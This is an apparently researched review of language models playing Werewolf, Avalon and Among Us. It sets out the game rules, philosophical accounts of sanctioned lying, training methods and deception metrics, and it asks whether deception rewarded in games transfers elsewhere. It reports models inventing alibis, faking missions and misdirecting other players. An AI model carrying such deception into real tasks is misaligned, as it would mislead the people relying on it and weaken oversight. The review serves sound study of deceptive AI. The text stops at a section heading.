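# Language models in Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, and whether deception learned there carries over

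## The games, the terms and the question

Hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, give every player a secret role, and a minority of players must hide theirs from everyone else. The best known are Werewolf (also called Mafia), Avalon and Among Us. The minority wins by lying and misdirection, while the others win by working out who is lying. Since 2023, researchers have used these games to study language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers only instruct a model to play. Others train it by rewarding it for winning, which a player in the minority rarely does without lying. The worry is that a model rewarded for lying in a game may also lie more in settings where nobody has agreed to be lied to.

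The teams have different names in each game, so this report uses "the deceptive side" for the players who win by concealing their role and "the honest side" for those who win by identifying them.

### The rules

Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student in Moscow, invented Mafia in 1986, and Andrew Plotkin gave it the werewolf theme in 1997. Groups play with many different sets of roles. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical version with seven players: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three plain Villagers. The Werewolves know each other, and everyone else knows only their own role. At night the Werewolves choose a player to kill, the Seer learns whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player without knowing whom the Werewolves have picked. If the Doctor picks the same player,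 nobody dies. In the morning the players hear who died, speak in turn and vote, and whoever gets the most votes is out. The honest side wins when both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win when there are as many of them as there are other players.

Avalon is played by five to ten people, and nobody is eliminated. About a third of the players are evil and know one another, with exceptions for some special roles. Each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission and everyone votes on it. If the team is approved, its members each secretly play a success or fail card, and one fail card is usually enough to make the mission fail. Evil wins if three missions fail or five proposals in a row are rejected. One good player, Merlin, knows who most or all of the evil players are. If three missions succeed, good wins unless the evil Assassin can then identify Merlin. Merlin therefore has to guide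 the other good players while hiding this knowledge.

Among Us is a 2018 video game set on a spaceship. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version for language models, in which five crewmates do tasks around the ship while two impostors pretend to do tasks, move through vents and kill crewmates. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss for three rounds and then vote someone out. The crewmates win by finishing all their tasks or removing both impostors. The impostors win if they outnumber the crewmates or if 50 steps pass.

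The research also covers two related games. One is One Night Werewolf, which has a single night, one discussion and one vote. Some roles swap players' cards during the night, so a player can change teams without knowing it.

In Secret Hitler, a liberal majority and a fascist minority elect governments that draw and enact policy cards. The deck holds more fascist cards than liberal ones, so a fascist who passes a fascist policy can blame the draw. Liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or executing the player who holds the Hitler card. Fascists win by enacting six fascist policies or, once three have passed, by getting that player elected chancellor.

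### One day in an invented village

In an example game, Ana and Boris are the Werewolves, Chen is the Seer, Dora is the Doctor, and Emil, Farah and Goran are plain Villagers. During the night, the Werewolves kill Goran, Dora protects Emil, and Chen checks Boris and learns that he is a Werewolf.

Farah speaks first and says that she is a Villager with nothing to report, which is true and honest. Chen announces that he is the Seer and that Boris is a Werewolf, which is also honest. Boris replies with two lies, that he is the real Seer and that he has checked Chen and found a Werewolf. Ana observes that two people now claim to be the Seer, that one of them must be lying, and that Chen was very quick to accuse. All of this is true, but she says it to turn the other players against Chen, and she stays silent about Boris for the same reason. She deceives without lying in both cases.

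Dora, the Doctor, says that she is a plain Villager. She is on the honest side, but she lies so that the Werewolves don't kill her next. Finally, Emil says that Chen is a Werewolf. He believes this but is wrong, so he has made an honest mistake. Ana, Boris and Emil vote for Chen, Chen and Farah vote for Boris, and Dora abstains. Chen is out. Two Werewolves now face three others, and one more successful killing wins them the game.

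### Lies, deception and permission

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to be believed. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar definition as the traditional one. It has four conditions, which are that a person makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to actually be false. Emil's false accusation and Ana's remarks are not lies under this definition, because neither speaker believes that what they are saying is false.

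Deception is broader than lying and includes any statement, silence or act meant to mislead. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, as quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, lists misleading true statements, acts that give a false impression, and the deliberate withholding of information. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso make a similar distinction for models. In their example of deception without lying, a player diverts the discussion to other, true things. They also class a model's hallucinations (confident errors of fact) as lying without deception. This fits poorly with the traditional definition, under which a hallucination is closer to Emil's mistake.

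In these games, describing a statement as one a language model "takes to be false" need not assume much about the model's beliefs. The model's instructions state its role, so a model that plays a werewolf and denies being one is contradicting information it has been given.

Sanctioned deception is deception that the rules or instructions of a task permit or require, and it includes everything Ana and Boris did. Philosophers disagree about whether it is dishonest. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly consented to hear untruths, because that person has given up the right that a lie violates. Thomas Carson holds that a speaker lies only if he warrants, meaning promises or guarantees, that what he says is true. Two hardened negotiators who both expect false statements about their best price give no such guarantee, so on his account they do not lie.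 Don Fallis at first held that a speaker lies only if he believes a norm against saying false things is in force, and a werewolf player could argue that the game suspends that norm.

Anthropic takes a similar view in the constitution it has published for its Claude models. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which both speakers know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. A model that lies to a user at the user's request therefore doesn't break these norms. Even the commentator thezvi, who treats honesty as a hard constraint with rare exceptions in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, allows falsehoods that everyone has agreed to permit, as in the negotiation game Diplomacy.

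The opposite answer is that an agreed lie is still a lie. The traditional definition doesn't mention consent, and Boris meets all four of its conditions: he tells other people something he believes is false, and he wants them to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of Grotius-style definitions find them too narrow and morally lax, since they excuse deceptive falsehoods by not counting them as lies. Fallis also changed his view after counterexamples. His later version requires only the intention to communicate something one believes false, which makes Boris a liar again.

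Werewolf also fits Anthropic's exemption less neatly than it first appears to. Emil has agreed to a game with lies in it, but he doesn't know that Boris is lying about being the Seer, and the lie would be useless if Emil knew. So the claim hardly counts as performative, which would require both speakers to know it isn't sincere. If anything excuses it, it is the other test in the same document, which defines deception as creating false beliefs that people have not consented to and would not consent to. The excuse then depends on an agreement made before play began, and a model would have to keep track of where that agreement stops.

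The traditional sense of "lie" lets a researcher count a werewolf's lies without first deciding whether it was wrong to tell them.

### Why researchers picked these games

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso complain that earlier studies of deception in language models mostly either checked whether a model made a false statement or had it choose between two options. In a hidden-role game, the lies are open-ended. The researchers gave their models only the rules, without sample lies or a cunning personality to imitate, so any deception had to come from the models' own attempts to win.

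The other attraction is that the ground truth is known. The software assigns the roles and records every move, so a researcher can check each claim against the facts, whereas in ordinary conversation it is often hard to establish what a speaker knew. Wins and losses also provide a score for training, and the task gets harder as the opponents improve. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso go further and propose the game as a proxy for how AI agents deal with people. That is a large assumption, because most people who deal with an AI agent are not playing a game that involves lying.

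### How a model learns to play

A language model's output depends on its input text and on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Prompting changes only the input text. To try to improve how a model plays the werewolf, a researcher can add advice, examples or notes from past games to the instructions, but these affect the model only while they remain there.

The other methods change the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect examples of good play, such as speeches by human werewolves who went on to win, and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce similar text, including lies.

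Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples for the model to copy. The model plays and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. When training starts from an already trained language model, this is called reinforcement fine-tuning. In Werewolf, the score can be as simple as one point for a win and none for a loss. It doesn't reward lying directly, but if werewolves who claim to be the Seer win more often than those who don't, training over thousands of games makes that false claim more likely.

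In self-play, a model trains against itself and saved earlier versions of itself, so that improvements in lying can drive improvements in detecting lies, and vice versa. Xu and colleagues describe population-based training as a generalisation of self-play that uses a pool of varied opponents instead of versions of one model.

In preference training, a person or another model compares two outputs and marks the better one, and the model's weights are adjusted so that it produces more outputs like that one. Developers use this method to make chatbots helpful and honest. It can also train a model to deceive when playing a werewolf, if the speech marked as better is the one that fooled more villagers.

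Some agents are trained without changing the language model inside them. Xu and colleagues, for example, trained a smaller, separate network to choose among moves that the language model suggested. Anything that network learned is absent when someone uses the language model for something else.

### Learning to deceive without words

Programs played hidden-role games before language models could. DeepRole, a 2019 system that Xu and colleagues count among the forerunners, played Avalon without communication. The earlier work closest to this report's subject is *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022), which rewarded agents directly for misleading others about their role.

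The game Rescue the General has no speech. Soldiers move and shoot on a grid. In the main scenario, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them, while a lone red soldier tries to find the general and shoot him. A green lumberjack's only goal is to harvest trees. The red soldier can see who is on which team, but the blue soldiers cannot. Deception here means moving the way a harmless player would.

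The bonus rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For each possible action $a$, the red agent estimates how much the action would raise or lower another player's belief that it is red:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a \mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a \mid h)\,P(z)}$$

The numerator is the probability that a red player would do $a$ in the situation $h$ that the observer thinks the agent is in. The denominator is the same probability averaged over all roles $z$, weighted by the observer's current belief $P(z)$. The agent receives $-\log \rho$ as extra reward. Suppose blue thinks a soldier has a 20% chance of being red, and the soldier takes an action that red players take 50% of the time and others take 5% of the time. Then $\rho$ is about 3.6, blue's suspicion rises to 71%, and the soldier's extra reward is about −1.27. An action that red players take 10%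 of the time and others take 30% of the time would instead lower the suspicion to 8% and give an extra reward of about 0.96. If the observer already knows the soldier's role, no action changes that belief, so the extra reward is zero.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four runs with the bonus for red and four without. Blue assigned an average probability of 0.707 to each player's true role when red had trained without the bonus, and 0.617 when red had trained with it. The second figure is below the 0.659 that blue would have got by ignoring the game and counting how many players each team has. The direction of the difference is plausible, but the two groups' 95% intervals overlap, and the interval for the runs with the bonus includes 0.659. Red's average score was only slightly higher with the bonus, at −7.21 compared with −8.71, on a scale where red loses ten points for losing and gains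 ten for killing the general.

Red had strong reason to hide but did not learn to do so from the game's own rewards. The researchers attribute this to deception being either less useful to red than they had expected or too hard to discover. The neutral green player did learn to deceive, without a bonus for deceiving. They suspect that red had begun to pass itself off as green, blue had turned hostile to green, and green had to stop looking like green to survive. So rewarding an agent for winning does not guarantee that it learns to deceive, and an agent may learn to deceive even when nobody intended it to.

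### The question

Those agents can only act inside Rescue the General, with moves such as stepping north or firing a gun, so it makes no sense to ask whether they became less honest in general. It does make sense for a language model, because the same weights that play the werewolf can also draft a contract or report on whether a piece of code works. The question is whether rewarding a model for lying in games that allow it makes the model lie more in tasks that don't.

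If deception learned in these games carries over, that is transfer, meaning a change that training causes in a model's behaviour outside the training task. Causation is the hardest part to show, because a model that lies in a game and also lies to a customer may have done both before it was trained on the game.

Training a model to play a werewolf could teach it the narrow lesson "lie when the rules make you a werewolf" or the broad one "say whatever gets the reward". Both lessons produce the same speeches in the game, so researchers cannot tell from the model's win rate which one it learned. It may learn only the narrow lesson, since its instructions make clear that this is a game, and many people play Werewolf for years and stay honest at work. But it may learn the broad one, since the training never penalises it for doing so and changes weights that it uses for everything else.

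The same question applies to lie detection. A model trained on the honest side may get better at spotting liars, and that skill might or might not help it detect a fraudulent email or lies from another AI system. People would welcome that kind of transfer. The two questions need separate evidence because either skill could carry over without the other.

Playing these games could change a model's ability to deceive elsewhere, meaning how well it deceives when it tries, or its propensity to deceive, meaning how often it does so when it has a choice. Ability can grow without propensity, just as acting school makes people better at feigning grief but no more likely to feign it in their own lives. A model's win rate as a werewolf is evidence of ability but very little evidence of propensity, because a werewolf that tells the truth about its role will normally lose. Greater ability is still a concern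 on its own, since it would make the model's lies harder to catch if it came to lie for some other reason. To measure ability, a researcher tells the model to deceive and counts how often it succeeds. To measure propensity, the researcher gives the model a task in which lying would help, without telling or allowing it to lie, and counts how often it does.

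## How deception and detection are scored in a game

The simplest score is the share of games that a model wins in each role. It needs no judge, but a model can win for reasons other than playing well. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a player may win despite bad decisions because its teammates are strong, and that a werewolf may go unnoticed by echoing honest players while contributing little.

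Win rates also depend on the game's rules. In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) ran games of Among Us in which copies of one model played every role. Across 21 models, four crewmates beat one impostor in 94% of games but two impostors in only 46%.

A model can also win often despite careless reasoning. *QUACK* (2026) covers a similar game in which Geese try to find the Ducks hidden among them. GPT-5.5 won 81.1% of its games as the Geese, the highest rate of any model on that side. Yet it fabricated 16.4% of its claims about where players had been, and 12.1% of its accusations had no support in anything it had seen or heard.

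### Deception Elo

A win rate also ignores how good the opponents were. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso correct for this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Each model starts at 1500 and has two ratings, a Deception Elo from its games as an impostor and a Detection Elo from its games as a crewmate. For an impostor rated $R_i$ facing crewmates with an average rating of $R_c$, the expected chance of winning is

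$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_c-R_i)/400}}$$

After the game, the impostor's new rating is

$$R_i' = R_i + 32\,(S-E)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose an impostor rated 1500 beats crewmates who average 1600. Its expected chance was about 0.36, so its rating rises by 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points. If it had lost, it would have dropped by only about 12 points, because a loss was the likelier result. The ratings have no upper limit, so they can keep rising as models improve.

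Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran a tournament of 2,054 games among 18 models that were popular in April 2025. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than the others as impostors, with DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the strongest. As crewmates, the smaller and non-reasoning models did about as well as the frontier models. The researchers concluded that frontier progress was improving deception more than detection. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeats this conclusion, citing Deception Elo as evidence that reasoning models are often excellent at producing deception but worse at detecting it.

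The tournament's design could produce part of this gap on its own. The software drew each game's players at random from the 18 models, so a model playing impostor made up half of its team and a model playing crewmate only a fifth. One good crewmate therefore affects the result less than one good impostor, and Detection Elo would vary less between models than Deception Elo even if the models differed just as much in both skills. Both impostors also get the same result, so a model voted out at the first meeting still gains points if its partner goes on to win.

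The more basic problem is that an impostor can win without deceiving anyone. It could stand in an empty room until the 50-step limit, or kill so quickly that the crewmates hardly get to hold a meeting. In Mirakhor's comparison, an impostor who talks three crewmates out of voting at every meeting could end up with the same rating as one who kills twice in the first three turns and never speaks again.

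Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed something close to the empty-room case in *Lies We Can See*, for which they built a version of Among Us inside Minecraft. When they limited impostors to what their characters could see, the impostors killed nobody in ten games. They still won one of those games because it ran out of steps.

### Separating the skills in Mini-Mafia

Wins measure deception and detection better when players have few other ways to win. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. In every game, the mafioso kills one villager during the night and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. The detective has to convince the remaining villager of the mafioso's identity, the mafioso has to discredit the detective, and the villager has to decide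 whom to believe. The detective and the mafioso normally vote against each other, so the villager's vote decides the game.

Costa and Vicente model the mafioso's chance of winning, $p$, as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d)$$

Here $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and $v$ is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between $m$ and $d$. If $m$ exceeds $d$ by 1 and $v$ is 1, the mafioso wins 73% of the time. If $v$ is 0, the villager votes at random.

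They tested ten models in 140 of the 1,000 possible combinations, with 100 games for each, or 14,000 in total. They then tested the formula on combinations they hadn't used to fit it. Its squared error was 77% lower than if they had forecast 50% for every combination, so three numbers per model capture much of what happens in this small game.

The three skills were quite separate. Grok 3 Mini, a small model, was the best villager and voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model on most other tasks, voted correctly 50.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. As detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of games, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of games. A mafioso playing against Llama's detective therefore often has no accusation to answer, so its plain win rate would partly reflect the detective's silence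 rather than its own skill at deception.

The names suggest something more specific than the quantities measure. A higher $v$ helps the more skilled speaker, so when that is the mafioso, a villager with better "detection" is wrong more often. In the example above, raising $v$ from 1 to 2 raises the mafioso's chance from 73% to 88%. It may be better to think of $v$ as responsiveness to argument. And $m$ includes anything that wins votes for a mafioso, whether or not it is deceptive. Detectives gained about seven percentage points from speaking last, and players named Bob did about two points better than players named Diana.

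### Comparing models with skilled humans

Song and colleagues score a model's choices instead of its results. They collected more than 100 hours of a televised Werewolf show and picked out decisive moments for the most valuable player on the winning side. A model sees what that player knew at the time and answers multiple-choice questions on inferring roles, judging strategy, reasoning about deception, choosing persuasive statements, and weighing alternative actions. The correct answer is what the human did. In a second test, the model infers the opponents' roles and casts a vote, which the researchers compare with the human's.

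Scoring votes this way fixes a flaw in earlier work, which often counted a vote as good if it was against a player on the other team. Voting against a fellow werewolf to look innocent can be excellent play for a werewolf. In one of the speech questions, a werewolf's best move is to publicly name two players with special powers, which secretly tells the other werewolves whom to kill. Checking whether that statement is true would not measure its strategic value.

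About half of the models scored below 0.50. This suggests a gap between them and strong human players, but it doesn't measure how well the models deceive. A good werewolf often has several promising moves, and this test accepts only the one that a particular winner made. Recognising a clever lie in a list is also easier than inventing and defending one.

### Judging single statements

None of these scores measures whether a particular statement was deceptive. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) has the players judge each statement in a game of Werewolf just after it is made. The speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it was an omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players record whether they think it was deceptive and rate their suspicion of the speaker from 0 to 1. The speaker's answer separates deliberate deception from a mistake,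 which checking the statement against the facts cannot do.

Each listener's running suspicion is 70% the newest rating and 30% the previous value. If a listener's suspicion of Boris is 0.2 and his next statement is rated 0.8, the suspicion rises to 0.62. Over 100 games, suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62%, while suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%.

According to the summary of results, werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, and listeners were right in 71–73% of the cases where they flagged a statement as deceptive. The detailed tables don't match this summary. In one of them, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements (76%) as deceptive, and plain villagers labelled 107 of their 150 (71%). Either villagers deceive almost as often as werewolves, or the models label any hedging or holding back as deceptive. Agarwal and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and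 note that villagers often admitted to cautious omissions.

The high rate also makes the listeners look better than they were. About 72% of the judgments in the accuracy table concern statements that the speaker had labelled deceptive, so a listener who flagged statements at random would have been right about 72% of the time. The AUROC corrects for this by measuring the chance that a random deceptive statement draws more suspicion than a random honest one. The listeners scored between 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing, so they could barely tell which statements the speakers considered deceptive.

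### A score that tracks the role

As a shortcut, many researchers treat everything the deceptive side says as deceptive and everything the other side says as honest. In the invented village of the previous section, Dora's lie about being a plain Villager would count as honest because she is the Doctor. If Boris the Werewolf truthfully said that Goran had died in the night, which everyone knows, it would count as deception.

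The errors might not matter much if they were rare. A more serious problem is that players with different roles know different things, have different goals and have different things to report, so they talk differently for reasons unrelated to deception. A detector could score well by learning to recognise any of these differences.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, show how badly this can go. They analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. A simple text classifier could tell the werewolf side from plain villagers with 88.1% accuracy, which sounds like a good lie detector. But the same kind of classifier could tell the Seer, Witch, Hunter and Guard from plain villagers with 89.8% accuracy, and all of these players are on the honest side. The classifier did slightly better when there was no deceptive side to find. (Statements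 from the same game could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have inflated both figures.)

For their main comparison, Cui and colleagues kept only ordinary werewolves and ordinary villagers, because these roles have no special abilities to talk about. After adjustment for the model and the length of the statement, werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty. They also used more words counted as emotional, but almost all of that difference came from one Chinese word, *tai*, meaning "too", as in "too much of a coincidence". Without it, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 emotional words per 100 words.

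Human raters who didn't know the speakers' roles found that werewolves over-explained more and tried more openly to seem trustworthy. Five language models correctly identified a speaker's side from one statement 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These differences may be related to lying, but nobody checked whether any of the statements were true. Werewolves also know who their teammates are, while villagers don't. Cui and colleagues also had six models speak at the same point in the same game, first as a villager and then as a werewolf instructed to speak as a villager. The models used more words of certainty as werewolves. Differences in the public conversation can't explain this result, but the comparison doesn't isolate deception because the identity and the instructions changed together.

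Ratings made by a language model can have the same problem as word counts. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had GPT-4o-mini rate each action in their games for lying and deception, then used the ratings to test probes that look for deception inside a model. They note that the deception label is "very correlated" with being an impostor. A score that measures deception should detect Dora's lie. To show that it measures deception, a researcher also has to hold the role fixed and vary the deception, for example by comparing a werewolf's misleading statements with the same werewolf's sincere ones.

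### Measuring what other players believe

Deception is meant to change what someone believes, so Mirakhor measures beliefs directly. In AmongUs-X, an extended version of the Among Us simulator, every living player gives the probability that each other player is an impostor. Players do this at each meeting before anyone speaks and again just before the vote.

Two of the eight metrics matter most here. Detection skill is one minus the average squared error of a player's probabilities, so a perfect detective scores 1. Deceptive efficacy is the average drop in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor over a meeting:

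$$\Delta S_i = \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{j \in O_i}\left(b_j^{\text{before}}(i)-b_j^{\text{after}}(i)\right)$$

Here $b_j(i)$ is crewmate $j$'s probability that player $i$ is an impostor, and $O_i$ is the set of living crewmates who gave both answers. If three crewmates start at 50%, 40% and 30% and end at 30%, 40% and 20%, the impostor's deceptive efficacy is +0.10. A negative value means the crewmates became more suspicious.

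The other six metrics measure how much a speaker shifts the group's voting intentions, how much a listener's beliefs change, whether a team agrees on a target, whether players' claimed locations match their real ones, how well teammates coordinate without a private channel, and whether a player both survives and makes progress.

Mirakhor ran 8,718 games. In 1,920 of them, one of 21 models played every role. In the other 6,798, which involved 20 models, one model played all the crewmates and another played all the impostors. In these mixed games, models with better detection skill had higher ratings as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.81. For impostors, the correlation between rating and deceptive efficacy was only 0.22, and the 95% interval, from −0.10 to 0.42, included zero. When one model played every role, all 21 models had negative deceptive efficacy, between −0.167 and −0.005, which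 means that impostors on average left meetings looking guiltier than when they arrived. Impostors still won about a quarter of these games.

Mirakhor's conclusion that impostors win by killing and surviving rather than by deceiving is stronger than the data support. An impostor is guilty, so any useful discussion should make crewmates more suspicious of it. Suspicion might rise by 5 points for a skilled liar and by 20 for a poor one, and both would get a negative score. To measure the effect of the lying, one would need to know how suspicious the crewmates would have become if the impostor had stayed quiet.

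The simulator also makes lying harder and less natural. It gives impostors an alibi and a menu of three lies, and it rejects statements in which they give themselves away. It also checks claims about locations against the game's records and inserts "LIE DETECTED" into the listeners' instructions when one is false, so it is not surprising that the crewmates' suspicion went up. The results are weak evidence of how well a model would do with lies of its own against listeners who have only their own judgment.

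The correlation of 0.22 is also less certain than the headline result implies. Its interval reflects only the sampling of games and meetings. Treating the 20 models as a sample gives a much wider range, from roughly −0.25 to 0.60. Across the four game set-ups, the correlation varied from 0.07 to 0.48. In the games where one model played every role, the correlation between impostor win rate and deceptive efficacy was 0.65, although the thesis describes that relationship as essentially flat. This higher figure is confounded by detection ability, because a model that is bad at detection will both lose more games to its own impostors and be slower to suspect them.

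The stated beliefs also need to be read with caution. Mirakhor reports that they were almost perfectly calibrated in the mixed games, meaning that when crewmates gave players a 70% chance of being impostors, about 70% of those players were. But in the table behind this claim, impostors make up only 2% to 6% of the players being judged, while the game set-ups imply at least 20%. In the games where one model played every role, the share was a plausible 29%, and the stated probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average. Detection was also weaker than the thesis suggests by calling it "solved". The 21 models scored between 0.76 and 0.86 on detection skill, and giving every player a 29% chance of being an impostor would score about 0.79.

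### How far the two Among Us studies conflict

The two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that frontier models had become better than other models at deceiving but not at detecting deception, while Mirakhor found that larger models were better only at detecting it.

The disagreement over deception is mostly about what the word means. Deception Elo measures winning as an impostor, and deceptive efficacy measures a drop in suspicion during meetings. Reasoning models could be much better at the first and no better at the second, for instance because they plan their kills well. So Mirakhor's results undermine the name "Deception Elo" more than the tournament's results. They don't show that the reasoning models in the earlier tournament won without deceiving. Nobody measured players' beliefs in that tournament, and the players in AmongUs-X were mostly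 newer models, with a lot of help from the simulator.

The conflict over detection is more real, since both studies concern how well models do as crewmates. The make-up of the teams may explain much of it. Mirakhor's crews consisted entirely of one model, so all four or five crewmates shared any difference in skill, whereas a good detective in the earlier tournament usually had to work with four other models drawn at random. The improvement with size was also modest, with average detection skill rising from 0.80 for open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to 0.83 for those with 26 to 70 billion.

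Mirakhor's ratings are simpler than Elo because they depend only on a model's win rate in each role. But ratings from two more sophisticated systems still correlated only weakly with deceptive efficacy (0.19 and 0.17), so a more sophisticated formula doesn't make ratings a good measure of deception. Under those two systems, the correlation between crewmates' ratings and detection skill fell from 0.81 to 0.44 and 0.48, so ratings look like a mediocre guide to detection too.

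### Deception without words

Most of these measures cover speech, but an impostor can also deceive through actions, such as pretending to repair a wire. Ahn and colleagues designed MineAmongUs, a Minecraft version of Among Us, to capture this kind of deception. Eight agents, two of them impostors, move around a 3D world and run on models that can process both images and text.

Two of the researchers read the logs of 48 games and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act. Eleven are non-verbal, such as faking a mission, waiting for witnesses to leave before killing, and reporting the body of one's own victim. Twelve are verbal, such as inventing an alibi or accusing the accuser. A language model then labelled the remaining games and agreed with the humans nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The labelling draws on a private note in which the impostor states the purpose of each move. The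 note helps distinguish a faked mission from aimless wandering, but this depends on the impostor describing its intentions accurately.

Ahn and colleagues compared different models and found that acting like an ordinary crewmate separated winning impostors from losing ones better than any other kind of deception. This correlation doesn't prove that acting like a crewmate caused the wins, and some of the best impostors relied mainly on verbal lies instead. Models that were good impostors also tended to be good crewmates, which fits poorly with the idea that recent progress has favoured one skill over the other.

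Deceptive efficacy also does not capture non-verbal deception before a meeting, because it is measured only from the meeting's start. An impostor that has faked its missions convincingly enters the meeting under hardly any suspicion, so its score can barely rise and can easily fall. The better it deceived the other players beforehand, the worse it is likely to score.

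## Prompted play and what it can show

In most of the studies above, researchers only prompted the models, without changing their weights. Prompting is cheap and works with commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change. But it limits what researchers can conclude about a model's honesty in other settings from the lies it tells as a werewolf.

### Inside a prompted player

A language model keeps no memory between replies, so whenever a player has to act, a separate program writes out everything the player needs to know, sends this text to the model and reads the reply. For Boris, the Werewolf in the invented village, the text begins with the rules and his role, including that Ana is his partner. It then gives a record of the game so far, such as Goran's death and what Farah and Chen have just said. It ends with a request, such as one for a speech to the village.

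Many programs ask the model for private reasoning before the speech. The model might write that Chen must be the real Seer and that a rival claim is Boris's best chance. The program keeps this reasoning from the other players, then asks for the speech and adds it to the record that everybody receives on their next turn. When the day ends, it asks for one player's name and counts the answer as Boris's vote. Everything Boris knows about the game is text the program has stored, so if the program left out Chen's accusation, the model would write Boris's speech as if he had never heard it.

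The length of this text was a problem in 2023, because models could read only a few thousand words at a time. Yuzhuang Xu, Shuo Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the Xu and colleagues in the first section, worked around the limit in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*. Their Werewolf program retrieved recent and informative statements instead of the whole discussion, and had the model reflect on them by answering questions about the state of the game. It also stored experiences from earlier games, scored by how each had turned out, and drew advice from those that resembled the current situation. This meant the agent could improve from game to game without retraining.

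Shenzhi Wang, Chang Liu and colleagues developed recursive contemplation for Avalon in the same year, mainly to help models cope with other players' deception. The model first infers what the others probably know and want, then drafts its thoughts and a speech. Before speaking, it considers how the others would take the draft and revises it. For a model playing Merlin, the second pass might reveal that the draft accuses two evil players with more confidence than an ordinary good player could have. Today's reasoning models do much of this drafting and checking without being told to.

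### Talk and votes in Hoodwinked

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) uses a small murder game to test whether a prompted model's lies change how others vote. The players search a four-room house for the key to escape, while one of them, the killer, tries to murder the rest. Anyone else in the room during a murder learns who did it. The survivors then each make one statement and vote, and the player with the most votes is eliminated. The innocent players win by escaping or by voting out the killer.

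Killers often denied the murder and accused someone else. When a witness named one killer, she replied that she had been in the bathroom the whole time and that the witness was framing her. O'Gara measured the effect of discussion by having the same model play every role and comparing games with discussion to games that went straight to the vote. Discussion helped the innocent side. With GPT-3.5, players voted out the killer in 43% of games with discussion and 32% without. With GPT-3 Curie, an older and weaker model, they did so in 55% and 33%.

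These averages combine two opposite effects. Players who hadn't seen the murder voted better after a discussion, because a witness could tell them who did it. Witnesses already knew, so discussion could only mislead them. Curie's witnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% with it. GPT-3.5's witnesses always voted correctly.

The 12-point drop is the most direct evidence in the study that lies changed votes, but it comes only from the weaker model. O'Gara also compared games with and without discussion, rather than games where the killer lied and games where the killer kept quiet. Some witnesses played by Curie may have lost track of what they had seen after reading several more statements, including wrong guesses by innocent players.

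O'Gara then had four models play against one another and compared killers that faced the same innocent model. The more advanced killer survived the vote more often in 18 of 24 comparisons. These included all 16 comparisons between an older model (GPT-3 Ada or GPT-3 Curie) and a newer one (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4), but only two of the eight comparisons within those pairs. Averaged over all opponents, GPT-3 Ada was voted out as the killer in about 53% of games and GPT-3 Curie in 61%, compared with 29% for GPT-3.5 and 31% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures.

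O'Gara first looked at the killers' actions to explain why the newer models survived. More advanced killers waited longer before the first murder, but they killed about as many people and were about as likely to kill in front of a witness (20% of murders, compared with 21% for less advanced killers). In 19 of 24 comparisons, voters who had seen nothing voted less often against the more advanced killer, whereas witnesses' votes barely favoured either. O'Gara concludes that the more advanced models were more persuasive.

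This is probably right, but it is an argument by elimination. The more advanced killers also let more innocent players escape, which changes who is left to vote and to suspect. A cleaner test would be to repeat the match-ups without discussion and see whether the newer models' advantage disappears. There is a hint that it might, because in the games with one model in every role, voters caught GPT-3.5 and Curie almost equally often when there was no discussion. But in those games the voters' model changed along with the killer's.

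### Conspiracies in Blood on the Clocktower

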